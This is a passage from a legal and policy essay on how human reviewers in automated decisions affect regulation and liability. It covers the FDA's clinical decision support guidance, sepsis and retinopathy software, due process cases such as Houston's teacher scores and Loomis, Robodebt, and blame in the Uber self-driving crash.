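The same gap affects Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a missile that a pilot fires at a target on a software-generated list counts as an ordinary guided weapon, and the program that put the target on the list does not count as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. The paper is partly meant to help the US military adopt such software, so the argument does not come only from campaigners for a ban.

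Nearly all military intelligence now passes through software, so a wider definition that covered every program with some influence on targeting would include maps and databases. It would also give governments that already resist binding rules another reason to refuse them. Negotiators could use a test like the one in the SCHUFA credit-scoring case, and ask whether the person who approves a strike draws strongly on the software's recommendation. A court can apply that test to a bank by examining its loan refusals, but applying it to air strikes would require records that armed forces rarely disclose, such as how long each officer spent reviewing recommendations and how often they rejected them.

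## Medical device rules that are lighter when a clinician decides

Like the rules on autonomous weapons, American medical device law is lighter when software only advises a person. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so its developer can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

These rules encourage regulatory arbitrage. Suppose a company writes a program that chooses a drug for people with asthma. The program is a device if it sends its choice straight to patients, but the company can probably stay outside device law if the program instead shows a doctor a list of approved drugs and explains where the list came from. The company therefore has a reason to involve a doctor even if the doctor adds nothing to the choice.

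### The four conditions

The exclusion in the U.S. Code applies to each function of a program separately, and a function must meet four conditions to qualify. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them.

One condition is that the software must not be intended to process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A program that analyses X-rays is therefore a device even if a radiologist checks every result, but a program that uses the radiologist's written report might not be.

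The software must also be intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. How often something is measured can affect whether the data qualifies. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

The software must support or make recommendations to a health professional, so an app that advises patients does not qualify. The FDA also reads this condition as excluding software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement.

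Finally, the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The exclusion applies to each function separately, so a company can sell an unregulated guideline library and a regulated alarm in one product. The FDA may assess how the library affects the alarm but may not regulate the library as a device. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, classify a whole chain of steps together.

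### What the clinician must be able to review

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the software, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any gaps, such as a missing test result.

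Two of the FDA's examples show how this information can determine whether software is a device. In both, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved drugs for a patient, in one case for cancer and in the other for depression. The cancer software provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows each drug's warnings, so it falls outside device law. The depression software does none of this, so it is a device.

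The condition sets no minimum accuracy, so the depression ranking might be just as accurate as the cancer ranking. A tool that shows its sources can avoid review even if it is much less accurate than an unexplained tool that must be reviewed. This makes some sense if the doctor is the safeguard, because a doctor can discount a weak study but can do little to check an unexplained ranking.

Machine learning makes the condition harder to meet. In another FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the condition partly because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation. For many models, developers can list the inputs and test results without accurately explaining why a particular patient received a particular score. The FDA does not exclude AI, but it expects adequate background information however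 complex or secret the software is.

### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA issued draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. The guidance does not bind companies, but it shows them when to expect the agency to act. The FDA's slides on the final version, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), explain that software did not meet the condition on recommendations if it supported time-critical decisions or gave a specific output or directive instead of a list of options.

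Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), which despite its title is a transcript of the 2022 guidance, gives the agency's reasons. The FDA thought that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer when they see only one than when they see several, and that urgency worsens automation bias because it leaves no time to consider anything else. The agency counted a risk score, or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, as a specific output.

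Critics thought the FDA's extra conditions went beyond the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee and argued that the conditions held back useful software. They had a point about single answers, because the Act refers to "recommendations" and does not require a list. The restriction on urgent decisions has firmer support in the text, because independent review takes time.

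The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the new version, software for urgent decisions no longer fails the condition on recommendations. It still fails the condition on independent review, as the FDA confirmed in a March presentation (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026), so the change makes little practical difference.

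The FDA changed its treatment of single recommendations much more. A program that gives only one answer still fails the condition on recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce device law against it. The agency's examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and one that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the second program predicted heart trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

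The developer will usually be the first to decide that only one option is appropriate, and a reviewer might want to check that judgement. The concession is also insecure for companies, because their software is still legally a device and they depend on the FDA choosing not to enforce the rules, much as companies in Utah's prescribing pilots do.

The 2026 guidance still defines automation bias and links it to urgency, but it omits the earlier warning about single answers. The FDA also asks for less explanation than before. In 2022 it asked developers to summarise the logic or methods behind a recommendation, whereas they may now summarise the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user. The FDA adds that developers should avoid overloading clinicians with information, which is sensible, because doctors are more likely to read a short explanation than a long one.

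Lawyers disagreed about the size of the change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought they were more than minor and found it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment first. They also quoted Commissioner Makary's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The updates change little for software for urgent decisions, which the FDA still regulates, but more for risk scores and single recommendations, many of which the agency will now leave alone.

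### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delayed treatment increases the risk of death. A hospital might want software that reads patients' records and alerts a nurse when a patient may be developing sepsis. The FDA lists this kind of alert as a device in both versions of its guidance. The table compares it with other designs for a sepsis tool. The entries for the alert and the hourly readings follow the FDA's examples, and the others are inferences from its examples on treatment orders and heart risk.

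| What the tool does | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a doctor who has diagnosed sepsis a standard set of orders from clinical guidelines | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Estimates the risk of sepsis over the next year from the patient's history and ordinary test results | Device | Probably a device that the FDA leaves alone |
| Estimates the risk over the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
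| Alerts a nurse that a patient may have sepsis now | Device | Device |
| Analyses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration | Device | Device |

The disease makes the decision urgent, and the FDA assumes that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The alert would therefore still fall under device law if the screen explained it better, if it were renamed a "suggestion", or if a doctor's signature were added.

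Before the FDA settled its view on decision-support software, hospitals had room to use it without clearance. Duke University Hospital did so with Sepsis Watch, which it introduced in the emergency department in 2018, when the agency had published only its first draft guidance. A deep-learning model scored patients from their electronic records, and a nurse watched the scores on a tablet. When a score was high, the nurse checked the patient's chart and phoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat for sepsis.

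The nurse and the physician did real work rather than rubber-stamping the model's alarms. The physician could examine the patient independently, but could not review why the model had raised an alarm, because it did not explain individual scores. The developers relied instead on testing, training and regular feedback from staff to earn clinicians' trust. Under the current interpretation, Sepsis Watch would probably fail the independent-review condition because the physician could not review the model's reasons and because the decision is urgent.

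Other hospitals also used sepsis software without FDA review, and it did not always work well. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model from the medical records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Staff who get that many alerts are likely to start ignoring them.

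In May 2026 Bayesian Health (2026) announced the first FDA clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. Clearance means the FDA found the product substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The company said such tools had historically been outside FDA oversight. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the history of Sepsis Watch and Epic's model supports the claim.

Being regulated as a device also has benefits that partly offset the incentive to avoid it. In September Bayesian Health announced that its monitor qualified for a Medicare add-on payment, which covers some of what hospitals spend on new technology. A hospital may therefore prefer a cleared product to an unregulated rival.

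### IDx-DR, a device that decides alone

The maker of IDx-DR chose to remove the clinician and accept full regulation. The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Without a clinician interpreting the photographs, the software either reports more than mild disease and recommends seeing an eye specialist, or advises another test in 12 months.

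The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through its De Novo pathway, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of expert image readers. The software correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

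Adding a doctor would not have brought IDx-DR within the Cures Act exclusion, because the system analyses images. Most primary care doctors cannot grade a retinal photograph, so they could not have checked its results. The company carries malpractice insurance partly because of this. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be responsible for its diagnoses, because the doctor who orders the test cannot verify them. The insurance also helps sales, since clinics would hesitate to buy a system if they could not detect its mistakes or afford to pay for them.

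If the software wrongly reports disease, the eye specialist will find a healthy retina and correct the error. If it misses disease, as it did for about one in eight affected patients in the trial, the patient may not be examined again for a year. The FDA could weigh that risk because it had trial results before the product went on sale. A developer that uses the Cures Act exclusion does not have to give the agency trial results.

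### A test of the developer's intention

The exclusion depends on what the developer intends, not on what clinicians do. If a doctor with thirty patients to see accepts the cancer software's top-ranked drug every time without opening any of the studies, the software still qualifies, because it was designed to let the doctor review the evidence. The exclusion does not require the hospital to allow time for that review, and nobody has to record how often doctors disagree with the ranking.

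California's No Robo Bosses Act uses almost the same phrase, but its test depends on how the employer made the particular decision. A regulator investigating a dismissal can ask what the supervisor read. Under the Cures Act, what a doctor read does not affect whether the software is a device.

One reason for the difference is that the FDA has to classify a product before anyone has used it. Another is that it regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states. The FDA also does not have to take a developer's word about intended use, because it can infer that use from labelling and advertising. A company that told hospitals its software saves doctors from reading charts would undermine its own claim about intended use. Under the guidance, some developers may also need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Such tests would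 help, though participants who know they are being observed probably check more carefully than they would on a night shift.

Congress also gave the FDA a way to bring excluded software back under device law. To do so, the agency must find that use of the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must consider several factors, including whether professionals have "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for a recommendation. This factor reflects conditions in a real clinic better than the developer's intention does. But the FDA would need evidence of harm, and developers of excluded software do not have to send it the malfunction reports required of device makers.

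### What full review might cost patients

Full review of every advisory program would also have drawbacks for patients. Software that can stay outside device law includes warnings about drug interactions, reminders about breast cancer screening and alerts about duplicate tests. Most of these apply published guidance that doctors already know. If developers needed clearance for each one, some hospitals would go without them and others would wait longer for updates.

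Sepsis software is a harder case because patients can die from a lack of access to it or from its errors. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports Johns Hopkins University's claim that the Bayesian Health system, which its researchers developed, had already cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. If so, more patients would have died had hospitals waited for clearance. The figure matches a 2022 study that compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. Faster responses may have saved lives, but wards that respond quickly may also give better care in other ways. Epic's model shows the opposite risk, that hospitals can also adopt a poor tool quickly.

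In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper's approach would base risk on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software under a clinician's continuous supervision would be treated differently from software that acts alone. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but warns that a framework that is too strict or too lenient could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, but also health systems and employers that pay for care.

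The paper does not change the current rules. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that formal guidance will follow. If the FDA adopts the two scales, a developer could still lower its regulatory burden by adding a supervising clinician, but the reduction would be smaller where an error could kill.

### The European classification

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no equivalent exclusion for software that a clinician can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a decision could cause, up to class III for death or irreversible deterioration. A sepsis alert would therefore probably fall into one of the higher classes, whoever receives it.

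The difference also affects everyday tools such as drug-interaction checkers. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the French industry association Snitem, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA gives drug-interaction warnings as an example of software that can stay outside device law. The same program could therefore need certification in the EU but not in the United States, even if doctors used it in the same way in both places.

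European developers therefore have less to gain from adding a clinician. The AI Act will also require human oversight of medical AI that needs this outside assessment. The assessment delays products, since certification often takes more than a year. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the device rules that would move some software into lower classes.

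## How a human decision-maker protects government decisions from legal challenge

An American public body gains a better defence in court by putting an official between its software and a citizen, much as a company can sometimes avoid medical device law by putting a doctor between its software and the patient. According to Crootof and colleagues, most successful legal challenges to American governments' use of algorithms have been on procedural grounds.

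### What due process requires

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". The part of this guarantee that governs how a state reaches its decisions is called procedural due process. It binds only public bodies, so a teacher at a public school can use it against their employer, but a warehouse worker at a private company cannot.

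The person must first have something the amendment protects. "Property" includes a job the employer can end only for good cause, and a benefit the person is entitled to by statute. The court then decides what procedure the state owed. The usual minimum is notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976, courts have settled the details by weighing how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to cause a mistake that a further safeguard would prevent, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

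This test does not mention a human decision-maker, but purely algorithmic decisions are vulnerable under it because, without an official, claimants often lose the explanation for a decision and the chance to respond to it. A claimant can ask a caseworker why a payment stopped and show her a document that proves her wrong. If a program stops the payment and nobody at the agency can explain the calculation, the notice gives the claimant nothing specific to dispute.

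When an official takes part in a decision, the agency can argue that the score was only one consideration and point to the official's own reasons. Appeal courts also tend to review official discretion leniently. In Wisconsin, for example, a defendant who says that a sentencing judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is hard when the judge gave several reasons.

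### Houston's secret scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score. Software from the company SAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the statewide average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by the score. SAS kept its formula secret even from the district, and the district did not check the results.

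In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural claim over their algorithmic scores before trial. The claim survived even though Texas law gave a teacher facing dismissal a representative, the right to cross-examine witnesses, a hearing examiner and a chance to address the school board. The court followed an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not run their own because the laboratory's samples no longer existed. Houston's teachers could not test their scores either, and their expert failed to reproduce them even with access to far more of the code than any teacher had.

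Each score depended on comparisons with other teachers, so to correct one mistake the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of everyone, which might have changed all the other scores. The district therefore told teachers that it would not recalculate individual results.

The district relied on the human in the loop as its defence, arguing that the score was merely one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider. The court said it "beggars belief" that an officer would or could freely disregard the measure the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom teaching with the scores. The district denied this, and the court did not resolve the dispute. If the allegation was true, the supervisors' ratings were not independent evidence.

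The teachers lost their other constitutional claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise measures. The case never reached a final ruling. According to the union's press release, republished by the education historian Ravitch (2017), the district agreed in October 2017 not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

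### Food assistance in Michigan, home care in Arkansas

Michigan's system for stopping food assistance shows that an official contributes little without authority to depart from the software. Federal law barred people fleeing prosecution for a felony from food assistance. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), Michigan used a program to compare recipients with a police list of outstanding felony warrants. When the program found a match, it closed the person's file and sent a notice of a "criminal justice disqualification". The notice did not identify the warrant or the household member at fault. The agency told its staff not to explain and to refer callers to the police.

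Walter Barry, a mentally disabled man in Detroit, received such a notice in December 2012. Decades earlier, his brother had given Walter's name to the police when they arrested the brother. An administrative judge ordered the state to restore the benefits in January 2013. In May, an employee in the agency's inspector general's office personally confirmed that the warrant was still on the list, and Barry's caseworker wrote that "the worker had to follow procedure and close the case again".

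Several people took part, and Barry had even won a hearing, but nobody removed the false warrant, so the same procedure cut him off again. The employee who checked the warrant compared the computer's output with the same source the computer had used. Checking for a warrant was also the wrong test, because a warrant does not show that a person is fleeing or that the police are actively looking for them.

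In 2016, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the policy broke the food assistance statute for that reason and that the notices violated due process. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process*, the ruling cleared the way for an estimated $60 million in back payments to low-income households, and the case closed in 2021.

Arkansas lost two lawsuits, but neither court held that a formula could never replace an official. Until 2016, nurses used their discretion to decide how many hours of home care the state would fund for people who might otherwise need a nursing home. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. In one of the lawsuits, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas entered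 judgment for a recipient, Ethel Jacobs, on her claims about inadequate notice, but she lost her claims that the state had no ascertainable standards.

Seven other recipients sued in state court. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), they alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* acknowledges that the trial judge ruled in May 2018 that the state had not properly notified the public of the change before adopting it. Automation thus exposes an agency to a further kind of legal challenge. A formula for every patient is a rule, which American agencies usually have to announce and open to public comment, while a nurse's judgement about one patient needs no public consultation.

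The state could not simply bring back the nurses' discretion. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal Medicaid official told Arkansas in June 2018 that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", because the agency had approved only the algorithm and would not approve a subjective method. Lawyers for the recipients disputed that reading of the rules. Because the judge had also barred the algorithm, the state had 870 applications waiting.

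Arkansas later adopted another tool, in which outside nurses assess recipients but an algorithm again determines the result. According to Midpage's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022), a federal appeals court let a new lawsuit proceed and held that recipients have a clearly established right to specific notice of a reduction. Using nurses did not protect the state from that claim, presumably because they gathered the information but did not decide the hours.

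The ACLU reports that in a similar case in Idaho, a court held that the benefits formula itself violated due process because it produced arbitrary results for many people.

### *Loomis* and the written warnings

In Wisconsin, a judge's discretion gave a risk score much stronger protection. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, software that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the defendant with similar people. Loomis scored high for pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

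The report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the secret formula prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy, that a prediction based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the software improperly took gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It accepted that letting the score determine a sentence would raise due process problems, but found that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had other, independent reasons for it.

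The court limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, which tell the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
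- some studies suggest that the software disproportionately rates minority defendants as high-risk;
- the software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the court cited the news organisation's own investigation of COMPAS.

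Loomis, like Houston's teachers, could not recalculate his score. The cases came out differently mainly because of how each court assessed the human's independence from the score. The Texas court examined how the district used its scores and did not believe that a hearing officer could ignore them. The Wisconsin court relied on the trial judge's explanation that he had used the scores only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. That may be true, but nobody can test it, and the judge had an obvious reason to defend his decision because Loomis had already asked for a new sentence.

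In a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson said judges who consider such tools should set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. This would give an appeal court more to examine, though a judge who had followed the score could still write down other reasons. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place.

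### Whether the warnings work

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested Wisconsin's solution of putting warnings beside the machine's prediction. According to Max Planck Law's summary, 878 Americans with jury experience considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The participants estimated the risk of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail, with and without the warnings. In the main design, they decided once before seeing the prediction.

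The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings into simpler language, added that the predictions were not very accurate, or showed the prediction from the start.

The researchers then tried stronger measures. They gave participants feedback, rewarded correct answers and added striking graphical warnings. Participants followed the machine less often, but they departed from it more when its advice was closer to the truth, so the warnings did not help them recognise bad advice.

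The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a judge who knows a score's weaknesses will discount it by the right amount. Its participants were jurors deciding bail in an online-style exercise, though, whereas judges pass sentence after hearing lawyers on both sides, and real judges do override risk scores. The warnings in *Loomis* helped make the use of the score lawful, whether or not they change any sentence.

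### Germany and Canada: deciding in advance which cases need a person

American courts usually consider the human's role after something has gone wrong, while Germany has a general rule on when an authority may leave the human out. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, permits a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. Software could therefore calculate a fixed fee if a statute authorised this, but it could not decide whether hardship justified waiving the fee.

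Tax assessments have a separate rule, and social benefits have a similar one. Authorities that use automated systems under the general Act must consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss. But they may skip the usual hearing before an automated decision, so the person has to object afterwards.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, instead bases its rules on a decision's impact. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places each system at one of four levels, from little or no impact that is easy to reverse (level I) to very high, irreversible impact (level IV). Software may decide alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision.

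The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose that, under a statute, anyone who files one day late loses a disability pension. Because an official would have no discretion, the general German rule would allow automation if a statute authorised it. The Canadian directive would probably require a human because losing a pension is serious, though that person could do little beyond checking the date. Conversely, a minor discretionary grant would need an official in Germany but might not in Canada.

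Canada's version is government policy, not a statute, and it depends on departments rating their own systems honestly. A 2025 revision gave existing systems until June 2026 to meet updated requirements. People must have a way to challenge a decision whatever the system's rating.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human review from a process that depended on it. The welfare agency had long compared the income that claimants reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When the figures differed, staff investigated and could ask employers for payslips. From 2015 the government automated most of this work and made claimants responsible for disproving the discrepancy. If they did not, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year.

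That calculation is wrong for anyone whose income varies. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, had an annual income of A$26,000. Averaging turned this into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when the person had correctly reported no earnings. The system then sent the person a demand to repay benefits they had been entitled to.

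The government conceded in 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. In 2021 a federal judge found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation under a first settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

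The debts would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had averaged incomes by hand, so the lack of a human decision-maker was not the only fault. But staff who had to obtain payslips would have found many of the errors and could not have sent out demands nearly as fast. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review and business rules that independent experts can examine. The government began consulting on one in late 2024. Separately, from 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law is due to require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people.

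### A right to a human, or to a well-tested machine

People who want a general right to a human decision argue that the state owes citizens a hearing from someone who can understand their circumstances and answer for the result. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) makes part of this case for courts, arguing that human judges must give reasons, can adapt a rule to an unusual case and currently enjoy more public trust than algorithmic ones. She also cites an experiment in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed, although the source of the data affected their views far more.

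The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects the general right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He argues that human officials are biased and inconsistent, and that their own reasoning is often hidden, so replacing a machine with a person may make decisions worse. Crootof's article cites evidence that juvenile court judges in Louisiana passed harsher sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Huq also argues that taking part in a decision or receiving reasons for it does not always require a human decision-maker. He instead proposes an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would require a state to test its tool and address errors, discrimination and threats to privacy.

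The American cases partly support him. Houston's teachers had human hearings and Barry had a caseworker, but they lacked a score they could test and a record that somebody would correct. If a court had required the school district to prove its software worked, that might have helped every teacher at once, whereas a sympathetic hearing officer could have helped only one.

Testing would not have addressed Barry's complaint, however, because a matching program could be right about 99 people in 100 and still confuse him with his brother. He needed to show that the match was wrong in his case, and his mother did so by taking him to the police, where an officer fingerprinted him. An automated process could in principle accept such evidence, but only if its designers had foreseen the problem. An official with authority to act on unforeseen evidence is therefore useful even when the tool is accurate.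 This is a stronger argument for giving people who dispute a result a right to human review than for requiring a human decision in every case.

Huq's right would also be hard for one person to enforce. A claimant would need data on many other people's cases to show that a tool was badly calibrated, and in Houston even the teachers' expert could not reproduce a score. Unless governments publish their tests or courts make them disclose the evidence, a benefits claimant can more easily show that nobody read the file than that the tool was badly calibrated.

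## Liability rules that push toward and away from a human

Like the public bodies in the previous section, companies can gain protection from keeping a human involved. If an automated system injures someone, the person who approved the decision or sat at the controls is an obvious person to blame. But as the first section noted, liability can also push people out of decisions if courts come to treat following the software as the standard of care.

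### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's examples include a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was testing with its own driving software hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the backup driver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian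 or predicted her path. Uber's design did not let the car brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to act. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. A year later, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, 2023, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*).

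Vasquez was partly at fault. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone, though her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program that Uber's employees used. The NTSB also found that failures by Uber contributed, including that it assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively, and did too little to prevent the complacency that sets in when people watch a system that usually works. Her lawyer added that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Although Uber made these choices, only Vasquez was prosecuted.

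Uber still settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor barred it from further testing in the state. Elish writes about public blame, and courts can divide legal liability differently. Crootof and colleagues apply the argument to legal liability, pointing out that a system's designers gain from having a human involved as long as that person has enough nominal control to justify holding them liable, even if that person has no effective way to change the outcome.

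Operators are easier to blame when they visibly could have intervened, which explains an exception that Elish describes. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The manufacturer took the blame, partly because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault and partly because the accidents did not become public for nearly two years, by which time investigators had traced the cause. Giving operators an override button can therefore help protect a company from blame, even if they have no time to use it.

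### What a reviewer who catches nothing is worth

An invented example shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose a developer's software makes treatment decisions for hospitals. One decision in 1,000 harms a patient, and each harm costs $500,000. If the developer pays for every harm, it expects to pay $500 per decision on average.

Now suppose a hospital doctor must approve each decision but catches no errors. The harm is the same, but courts place 80% of the liability on the doctor and the hospital, so the developer's expected payment falls to $100. The developer could pay for the doctor's time, perhaps by giving the hospital a discount, and still come out ahead if this cost less than $400 per decision.

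The result assumes that every injured patient sues and recovers in full. If only one in ten did, the saving would fall from $400 to $40. The result also assumes that the reviewer works for someone other than the developer, because employers usually have to answer for their employees' negligence, and that the hospital does not charge the developer for the extra risk. A hospital that understood the risk would want a price $400 lower or a promise that the developer would cover its losses, and the developer's advantage would disappear. In practice, contracts often favour the developer. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how AI companies limit their liability by contract, and how defendants in product cases have long pointed to human error to reduce what they owe.

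If the reviewer catches errors, everyone gains, but the developer receives only a fifth of the gain. Suppose a quick click costs $2 per decision and catches no errors, while a careful review costs $60 and catches half of them.

| Reviewer | Cost of review | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Developer's cost if 80% of liability shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
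| Quick click | $2 | $500 | $502 | $102 |
| Careful review | $60 | $250 | $310 | $110 |

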